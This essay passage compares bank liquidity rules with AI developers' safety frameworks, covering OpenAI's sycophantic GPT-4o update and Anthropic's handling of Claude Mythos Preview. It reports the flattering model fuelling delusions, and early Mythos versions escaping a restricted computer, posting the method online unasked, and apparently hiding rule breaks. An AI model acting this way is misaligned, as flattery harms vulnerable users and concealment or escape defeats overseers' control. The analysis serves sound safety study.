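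A legal limit on wholesale funding would have helped more than the capital rule. Building societies, which are lenders owned by their customers, were subject to such a limit, and Northern Rock had been one until 1997. Adrian Coles, who ran their trade association, said Northern Rock would not have ended up the same way if it had still been a building society. Coles had an interest in saying so, but a lender that obeyed the limit could not have copied Northern Rock's business model.

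### Two more ratios

The Basel Committee added international liquidity limits in Basel III, which it published in 2010. The liquidity coverage ratio is intended to ensure that a bank can survive a month of severe stress:

Liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows expected over 30 days

The ratio normally has to be at least 100%. The Committee generally requires a bank to assume it will lose 5% of stable, insured household deposits, 40% of many uninsured company deposits and all borrowing from other financial firms that falls due within the month.

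The second rule, the net stable funding ratio, covers a one-year period. The funding likely to stay with a bank over that year must also be at least 100% of the stable funding its assets require. Capital and debts due in more than a year count in full, stable household deposits count at 95%, and borrowing from financial firms due within six months does not count. A typical safe mortgage requires stable funding equal to 65% of its value.

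Suppose the imaginary bank owes £25 billion to households, £4 billion to holders of long-term bonds and £28 billion to financial firms. The debt to financial firms is all due within six months, £10 billion of it this month. If we ignore money coming in, the bank's expected outflow this month is £11.25 billion, made up of that £10 billion and 5% of the household deposits, or £1.25 billion. Its £8 billion of cash covers 71% of that outflow. Its stable funding is £30.75 billion, including its £3 billion of capital, and its mortgages require £33.8 billion, a ratio of 91%.

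The bank could pass the 30-day test by persuading some of its lenders to wait slightly longer. The table shows what happens if £4 billion falls due in 60 days instead of this month:

| Ratio | Minimum | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 8% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Liquidity coverage | 100% | 71% | 110% |
| Net stable funding | 100% | 91% | 91% |

The bank now passes the liquidity coverage test but has only postponed its problem by a month. To pass the stable funding test as well, it would have to replace about £3 billion of short-term borrowing with debt lasting more than a year. The markets Northern Rock borrowed from stayed shut for much longer than 30 days, so the stable funding test deals more directly with what went wrong there.

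### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with about $210 billion of assets, failed in March 2023. The new liquidity ratios in American law did not apply to it because the Federal Reserve had exempted most banks of its size in 2019. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published in April 2023, estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The missing rule would therefore probably have revealed this shortage before the bank failed, which is a point in favour of a longer list of rules.

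It would not have dealt with the bank's other main problem. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which were very unlikely to default but lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it intended to keep until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than their stated value, a loss almost as large as its equity of about $16 billion. The capital rules did not count this loss because the bank did not plan to sell the bonds. Its main capital ratio was about 12%, well above the minimum.

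On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Its customers were mostly technology companies with far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covered. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. The two amounts made up about 85% of its deposits. The liquidity coverage ratio assumes that a bank will lose 40% of this kind of deposit over a month.

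The supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks, and examiners had criticised its liquidity planning in November 2021. They were slower to act on its interest-rate risk. The bank's model had shown that this risk was too high, so in April 2022 the bank changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money. The measured risk fell, although the bank still owned the same bonds. This is poor evidence for false reassurance, because the managers had already seen the unfavourable result when they changed the model. The review also blamed a shift in supervisory policy that had made examiners reluctant to press banks without a lot of evidence.

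Credit Suisse, which failed the same month, is a better test of the longer list because the new liquidity rules did apply to it. On 15 March the Swiss authorities announced that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later they arranged its sale to UBS.

After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve's review proposed reconsidering which banks should face the liquidity rules and whether more of them should count losses on unsold bonds in their capital. Both ideas address what had just gone wrong. Tightening the 30-day ratio to match the run would restrict banks much more, because a bank that had to hold cash against 85% of its uninsured deposits could lend out very little of that money, and lending is a large part of what banks are for.

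The British government guaranteed Northern Rock's deposits three days after the first queues formed, and American regulators protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors two days after closing the bank. A guarantee can stop a run whatever started it, so nobody has to predict the cause. But if banks and their customers expect a guarantee, they have less reason to avoid the risks that make it necessary. This weaker incentive to avoid risk was one of the Bank of England's objections to easier emergency lending in 2007.

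## The flattering GPT-4o update and the harms OpenAI's thresholds did not track

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do, in its frontier safety framework. Ten days later it finished releasing a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. There is little evidence that the change to the framework led to the release.

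### The April 2025 framework

Under its revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. For each, OpenAI sets a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also requires them during development. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

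OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
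- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

Risks that do not meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking can become research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into this group, but it neither tracks persuasion nor lists it as a research category.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion as one of four categories. Its levels ranged from content no more persuasive than a low-quality article to content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High or above after safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, explaining that it did not fit the new criteria and that many of the challenges needed solutions at "a systemic or societal level".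 *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead assigns the problem to restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

The old persuasion category would probably not have caught the flattering update. OpenAI defined it by how well a model could change people's beliefs, whereas a flattering model mostly endorses the beliefs they already have. Someone comparing the model's arguments with newspaper opinion pieces might have found nothing unusual. The category's removal is still a useful example of what the five criteria exclude.

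### How the criteria exclude slow harm

A chatbot might slightly worsen the judgement or mental health of many of its users over a year. This path to harm is plausible, and the total could be severe. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If it contributed to death or grave injury for one in 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people. Whether the harm is net new is debatable. People have always flattered one another, but in 2021 nobody could have supplied constant flattery to 500 million people at so little cost.

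The harm is harder to measure because it depends on who the user is and what happens over months of conversation. A test that grades single answers captures little of this.

The last criterion excludes the harm most clearly, because the harm is gradual and the developer can usually change the model when complaints arrive. A slow harm could still qualify as irremediable if people noticed it too late to reverse it. But to list it beforehand, OpenAI would have to predict that people would notice too late, and have a good test for a harm that nobody was noticing.

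The framework excludes a risk that fails any one of its five criteria, however serious the risk is. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework therefore covers only specific, named and measurable risks. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. This is a reasonable division of labour, but OpenAI had also become more confident about its list. In 2023 it called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive", and in 2025 it wrote that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. The two statements are compatible, since a limited number may be more than the three OpenAI tracks.

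### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement with the user, which in this case included validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. Some of the internal detail comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

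GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect accuracy or safety, and others reflect whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

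OpenAI made other changes at the same time, including to the model's memory of earlier conversations and its use of fresher data. Each looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer three points above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer two points higher. If OpenAI adds either new signal alone, the honest answer still scores one point higher overall, but if it adds both, the flattering answer does. As with the chemical mixtures, testing each ingredient separately would reveal no problem. But unlike someone drinking river water, OpenAI could have tested the complete mixture for flattery before anyone else was exposed to it.

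According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. They gave these to some users in an A/B test, which compares versions by how people respond to them. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that its praise was absurd. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

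OpenAI described the restored version, which dated from late March, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Both descriptions may be right, since a model can flatter people less than HH did and still flatter them too much. The well-known failure lasted less than a week, but a milder form of the same problem continued for many users through the spring and summer.

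### What each check was for

OpenAI had several kinds of check, and they had different purposes:

| Check | What it covered | What happened with the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of usefulness | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
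| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus questions about suicide and health | Shortlisted versions scored well |
| Severe-risk tests, for potentially frontier models | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar hazards | OpenAI's account mentions no result |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The severe-risk tests may not have applied to this update. Under the April framework, OpenAI assesses an incremental update only if its capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly, and a change in manner does not meet that condition. Even if OpenAI ran the tests, a good result on biological weapons would not have shown whether the model flattered users.

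None of the other checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore had to weigh good scores and favourable user trials against the unease of some testers. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, some staff had already identified the problem that did not show up in OpenAI's numbers, and overruling them would be harder to excuse than overruling a vague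 feeling.

Neither account suggests that anybody at OpenAI cited the severe-risk thresholds as a reason to release HH. The mistake was to assume that an answer people like is good for them. This resembles step 3 of the argument about false reassurance, because people read a favourable result too broadly, but the result came from an ordinary product test. Commercial pressure is also a simpler explanation than complacency. By April 2025, how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside the company, and HH did well on it.

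The thresholds may have had an indirect effect by taking up time and authority that staff would otherwise have given to ordinary behaviour, as capital rules may have done at the Financial Services Authority. OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of tracked risks. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to follow progress, and seldom to stop a launch. But Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and it published its own framework a year later. One company's example is not conclusive, but it shows that a developer can have both a list of severe risks and a test for flattery, so OpenAI's priorities are the likelier cause.

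The hazard was also not new to OpenAI. In 2020 a policy researcher there, Gretchen Krueger, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found some of the answers disturbing. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, a month before HH, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, people inside the organisation had the relevant information, but the release process had no test based on it.

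### Counting people in distress

OpenAI also knew little about what happened after release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gave the company's first estimates of how common those signs were. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by then. It also shows how two versions of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, scored on deliberately difficult test conversations.

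| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Acceptable answers, August version | Acceptable answers, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people more than once. The numbers also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. In any group of 800 million people, some will be in a mental health crisis in a given week, and OpenAI gave no comparison with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

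The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are rare, as OpenAI acknowledged. If 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and 9,993 wrongly. Only about 6% of the people it flagged would show the signs. A small change in the error rate would greatly change the estimate.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The transcripts make it credible that the chatbot contributed, but individual cases can't show how often this happens or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

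After withdrawing HH, OpenAI began adding sycophancy to its release tests and promised that behavioural problems could block a launch even when user trials looked good. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. It already tested for suicide and self-harm, and the August model scored much better there than in the two new areas. This is some evidence, though weak, that developers improve what they test, although the three sets of conversations may differ in difficulty.

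The new tests also rely on judgements that experts dispute. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Long conversations are also hard to assess, because each answer can look acceptable while the whole exchange encourages a delusion. In October 2025, OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations, but in 2026 it still described recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

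### What the states allege

In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The claims in their complaints are allegations, not court findings.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users in order to keep them talking and sell subscriptions. OpenAI describes the flattery as an unintended result of training. The New York Times reporting supports an account between these two, in which OpenAI chose the version that brought users back, though it had not set out to make ChatGPT flatter them.

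Florida also alleges that OpenAI rushed the original GPT-4o in May 2024, giving it one week of safety evaluation instead of months to launch a day before a Google product, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If true, this would be a serious failure to test properly for hazards OpenAI had already listed, which a longer list would not have fixed.

The eight states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. This last claim is the most relevant to false reassurance, but the states are suing under consumer protection laws, which generally do not require a state to prove that anyone relied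 on a misleading statement. A ruling against OpenAI would not necessarily show that its statements had made people less careful. The claim also concerns safety testing in general, and few ChatGPT users are likely to have read a threshold result.

OpenAI replied, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate it. The states respond that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

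### Harm that accumulates

Some philosophers think that gradual harm could eventually be as serious as the sudden catastrophes on developers' lists. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event destroys or permanently cripples civilisation, from accumulative risks, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually push civilisation past a critical point. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* builds on this distinction and suggests that people neglect accumulative risks because of how they picture the causes of a catastrophe.

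Chatbots could together overload a health system even if none of them was dangerous on its own. Suppose that ten companies each offer a chatbot, that each chatbot raises demand for emergency mental health care by 2%, and that hospitals can absorb an increase of 15%. Seven chatbots add 14%, which the hospitals can manage, but the eighth takes the total to 16%. Every company could measure its own effect accurately and report that it was small. A limit of 1.5% per company would keep the total within capacity, but only if there were no more than ten companies. The right limit for one chatbot depends on how many others people are using, which its developer does not control. Toxicologists handle the same problem by adding exposures together in a hazard index, but nobody calculates one for chatbots.

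GPT-4o is only a partial example of this, because the flattery came from a single model and a tester could have found it by talking to that model alone. It was a hazard that OpenAI's thresholds omitted, not an emergent risk. Evidence is harder to obtain for the larger claim that chatbots are slowly damaging judgement or relationships across a society. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, but lonely people may also use a chatbot more.

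OpenAI replied that other policies should deal with such harms, and there are good reasons for that view. Reaching the Critical threshold can stop a model's development, and reaching the High threshold requires tight security against theft. Neither is a sensible response to excessive praise. Slow harm also leaves time for correction, and OpenAI needed only two days to decide that HH was a mistake. Adding flattery to the severe risks would have made the framework longer and probably less effective against weapons. OpenAI decided in 2026 to rewrite the framework, and the next version could still leave such harms to other policies.

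But another policy has to be able to stop the harm. In April 2025 the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it and the testers' doubts did not block the launch. OpenAI's promise to make behaviour a reason to block a release addresses that weakness, if the company keeps to it when the commercial cost is high. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

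No single company can apply the same remedy to the combined effect of ten chatbots. OpenAI was probably right that many problems of persuasion need society-wide solutions. Its examples were technical standards and state laws to help people identify AI-generated content. These may expose a faked video, but they would not show whether people were becoming more dependent on chatbots or whether more people were losing touch with reality.

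## Claude Mythos Preview and the hazard missing from Anthropic's thresholds

OpenAI released its flattering update even though some of its testers had doubts. A year later, Anthropic was more careful with a more dangerous hazard. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their systems. Although its safety policy had no threshold for cyberattacks and did not require this restriction, Anthropic tested for the hazard and acted on the results.

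### How cyberattacks left the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set thresholds for two kinds of hazard: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that automates AI research. It also named one other ability, "cyber operations", that might need stronger safeguards, although Anthropic did not yet know where to set a threshold. This meant significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks. One example was finding zero-day flaws, which are flaws the software's makers do not yet know about.

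Anthropic promised to consult experts on models' cyberattack abilities, run tests before or after each release and document any important results. It also said it would consider giving users different levels of access or releasing the most capable models in phases. The required tests made cyberattacks a listed hazard at this point, but no test result would automatically have led to stronger safeguards.

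The company said these assessments should lead to a threshold in a later version. Instead, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the entry. Its four thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not explain the removal. They suggest that the company may have come to believe that cyberattacks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

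This would fit the policy's very high bar. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that closed hospitals for a week and cost $20 billion would be a disaster, but it might not qualify. Anthropic also said the policy was not designed to be comprehensive, so careful readers had fair warning. The high bar is a good reason not to set a threshold yet, but a weaker reason to drop the promise of tests, because without tests nobody can tell how close a model is to the bar.

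An early version of Mythos Preview entered internal use on the same day that version 3.0 took effect. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it "kind of wild" that Anthropic left cyberattacks out when it already knew about the model. But the timing doesn't establish that Anthropic knew by then how good the model was at hacking. Anthropic has said only that early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities, and it has not said when it discovered the hacking ability.

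The later revisions make it clear that Anthropic chose to leave cyberattacks out of its thresholds. It published version 3.1 on 2 April, five days before it announced the model and the restriction, and three more versions by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, still has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks.

### What the cyber tests found

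Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Mythos Preview's abilities and safety tests, shows that the older hacking tests had become too easy. The model solved all 35 challenges in a public set on each of ten attempts. In a harder test of 1,507 tasks, where a model must reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

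Anthropic therefore relied more on work with real software. It found that Mythos Preview could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human guidance, and could often turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but had exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview exploited them very reliably, although this test left out some of the browser's defences.

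Anthropic also let outside testers examine the model's cyber abilities however they liked. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured test environment with up-to-date software. The networks it defeated had weak security and no active defenders, so these simulations are better evidence of danger to small, poorly protected organisations than to well-defended ones. The flaws in widely used software were more worrying, because they could expose organisations that had made no security mistakes.

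It is not obvious where Anthropic should have set a cyber threshold. Opus 4.6 would arguably also have crossed a threshold for finding unknown flaws, while probably only Mythos Preview would have crossed one for exploiting them reliably. A threshold based on a score on the 35 challenges would no longer have distinguished between Anthropic's strongest models. In 2024, the company stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because predefined tests might miss emerging risks.

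### The finding that risks remained low

Anthropic's overall conclusion was that "catastrophic risks remain low". It reached this conclusion by considering the policy's four areas, and cyberattacks were not among them:

| Hazard | Had the model reached the threshold? | Anthropic's assessment of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Hard to be confident | Very low but not negligible, given the safeguards |
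| Novel chemical and biological weapons | No | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Yes, like some earlier models | Very low, but higher than before |
| Automated research | No, but with less confidence than for any earlier model | Not dramatically changed |
| Cyberattacks | The policy had no threshold | Not part of this conclusion |

Anthropic treated the sabotage threshold as applying to Claude Mythos Preview and could not confidently rule out that the model also met the threshold for known weapons. It had safeguards for both and judged the remaining risk to be low. Someone who knew only the policy's thresholds and this conclusion would have had little reason to expect the company to hold the model back.

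Anthropic said it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview largely because of the model's cyber abilities. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to partners who maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. It stated in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Mowshowitz thinks a general release would have been catastrophic, and that the new policy's failure to identify this "should be alarming". If that is right, the risk was low only because Anthropic took a precaution that its policy did not require. Even if Mowshowitz is overstating the danger, the policy gave no guidance on the most important decision about the model.

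The hazard's absence from the Responsible Scaling Policy's thresholds does not mean it was missing from everything Anthropic had written about risk. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet its legal obligations, defines catastrophic risk as large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. A serious cyberattack could easily cause that much harm. In the footnote, Anthropic rules out only the Responsible Scaling Policy as the source of the restriction, so the compliance framework may have played some part, although Anthropic does not cite it as a reason.

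### Evidence against complacency

The release decision counts against the claim that an incomplete list must make people careless. Anthropic's leaders had a favourable conclusion about every hazard in the policy, but they did not treat it as a sufficient reason to release the model. Step 3 of the argument for false reassurance requires people to read such a conclusion as a statement about total risk, and Anthropic's leaders evidently did not.

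But the hazard was unusually easy to notice. Anthropic had named zero-day flaws in its policy a year earlier, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic had also mentioned tiered access and phased releases as possible responses, and Project Glasswing closely resembles them. The old entry on cyber operations may therefore have helped Anthropic prepare, even though it had no threshold and was no longer in the policy. If so, that is a reason to list hazards before anyone knows how to measure them.

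The harm from a general release would also have been quick and traceable to Anthropic. A company has strong reasons to avoid that kind of harm whatever its policy requires, but less reason to hold back a model that slowly makes its users more dependent. The case also involves a selection effect, because Anthropic's account of the decision would leave out any hazard it had failed to notice.

Anthropic's internal use of the model was less encouraging. Before letting staff use the early version widely, the company held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, the first time it had done so. The model passed, but staff later found that early versions occasionally took reckless steps to finish a task. In one test, a researcher told the model to try to escape from a restricted computer and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.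 In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke a rule and then apparently tried to hide it.

Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. Its automated checks did not simulate long sessions on networked computers well, and the trouble occurred in those sessions. A favourable result therefore led the company to accept a risk that its tests had not covered, though the result came from a review of the model's behaviour rather than a capability threshold.

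The company also reports that because Mythos Preview seemed so reliable, staff gave it more freedom and checked on it less often than they had earlier models. This is more direct evidence for step 4, that people take less care, than anything in the GPT-4o case. Less supervision can be reasonable if a model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also cancel out the improvement. Suppose an older model takes 10 harmful actions per million tasks and staff catch 80% of them, so 2 get through. A newer, safer model takes only 4, but staff now catch 40% of them, so 2.4 get through, slightly more than with the older model.

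Anthropic makes a similar point by comparing the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would by taking them on harder climbs. Anthropic did not see the same severe behaviour in the final version. The staff seem to have relaxed because of their daily experience with the model, and a longer list of thresholds would not have changed that.

### How far outsiders can rely on discretion

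In version 3.1, Anthropic stated more clearly that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification of a freedom it had always had. Outsiders have now seen the company use its discretion well once, but no rule requires it to do so again.

Mowshowitz argues that everything depends on trust, because a rule is unnecessary if Anthropic is willing to do the sensible thing and useless if it is not. This is too stark, because a company that is willing to act sensibly when that is easy may be reluctant when a competitor is about to overtake it. A published rule makes it harder to choose badly under that pressure. Williams and Freund make this point about Anthropic's old commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Breaking the commitment would have brought public scrutiny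 and perhaps government intervention.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a cyber threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. Both companies held back, so Anthropic evidently did not need a threshold to be cautious. But readers of OpenAI's framework could have predicted that a model like Astra would require stronger safeguards, while Anthropic's policy gave them no way to predict its decision. If Anthropic had released its own model, nobody could have accused it of breaking that policy.

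A company also keeps a good deal of discretion over a threshold it writes for itself. The February version of the policy set the threshold for novel weapons at "significant help" to people trying to make them. Anthropic acknowledged that, if this wording was read very literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already met the threshold by making people more productive. It said this was not what it had meant, and it revised the wording in May. The narrower reading seems sensible, but the company chose it after seeing the model's results. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of the policy, notes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, although it was easy to get the impression that they were binding. A cyber threshold would have made the company's decisions easier to predict, but it would not have bound the company.

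### From pass or fail to overall risk

Under the older versions, Anthropic had to decide whether each model needed a particular level's safeguards, so it concentrated on tests that could show whether a model had reached a threshold. Version 3.0 keeps thresholds but gives them less weight. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall level of risk, taking its models and safeguards together. It must also explain how it chose which threats to assess and why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

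This change addresses part of the problem with clean results. In a Risk Report, the company states its own assessment of the overall risk, which others can dispute, instead of leaving readers to infer it from a list of passed tests. Williams and Freund also relay Anthropic's argument that the old system gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

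Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They say no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and they welcome the coverage of models that only Anthropic's staff can use. They also think it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it would not honour. Their main criticism of the reports is that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

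Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and omits information that outside researchers would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review in other cases. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report and thinks it should next time. Evaluators embedded in the company may address some of this criticism.

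In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal system, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. According to Axios, the company also said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. The public might not have learned either of these things under a pass-or-fail system.

The core threat models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz calls it odd "even now" to exclude cyberattacks, though he acknowledges the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. An assessment of overall risk that considers only these areas has the same gap as a list of thresholds, and the word "overall" may make the gap harder to see. *Risk Report* does claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which at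 least requires the company to argue for completeness. But the claim appears in the misalignment section, so it cannot settle whether the report should have covered other hazards.

The rules about internal models have a similar gap. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to include an internal model in a report if the model significantly increases the risk from misalignment or automated research. A model whose only new danger was its skill at hacking would not have to appear in a report until Anthropic released it to the public. This may rarely matter, because a model with dangerous hacking skills would probably also raise the other risks.

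### Later Mythos-class models

In June 2026 Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When someone asked it about certain risky subjects, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the first partners would get it through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had expanded earlier that month from about 50 organisations. Anthropic released the next version, 5.1, in the same two forms.

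When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it wrote that Mythos-class models "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". The policy contains no such threshold for cyberattacks, so the company seems to have been applying an unwritten one. It has since formalized this practice. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, while the generally available models block most cyber work. These blocks also sometimes stop programmers who are only trying to write secure code.

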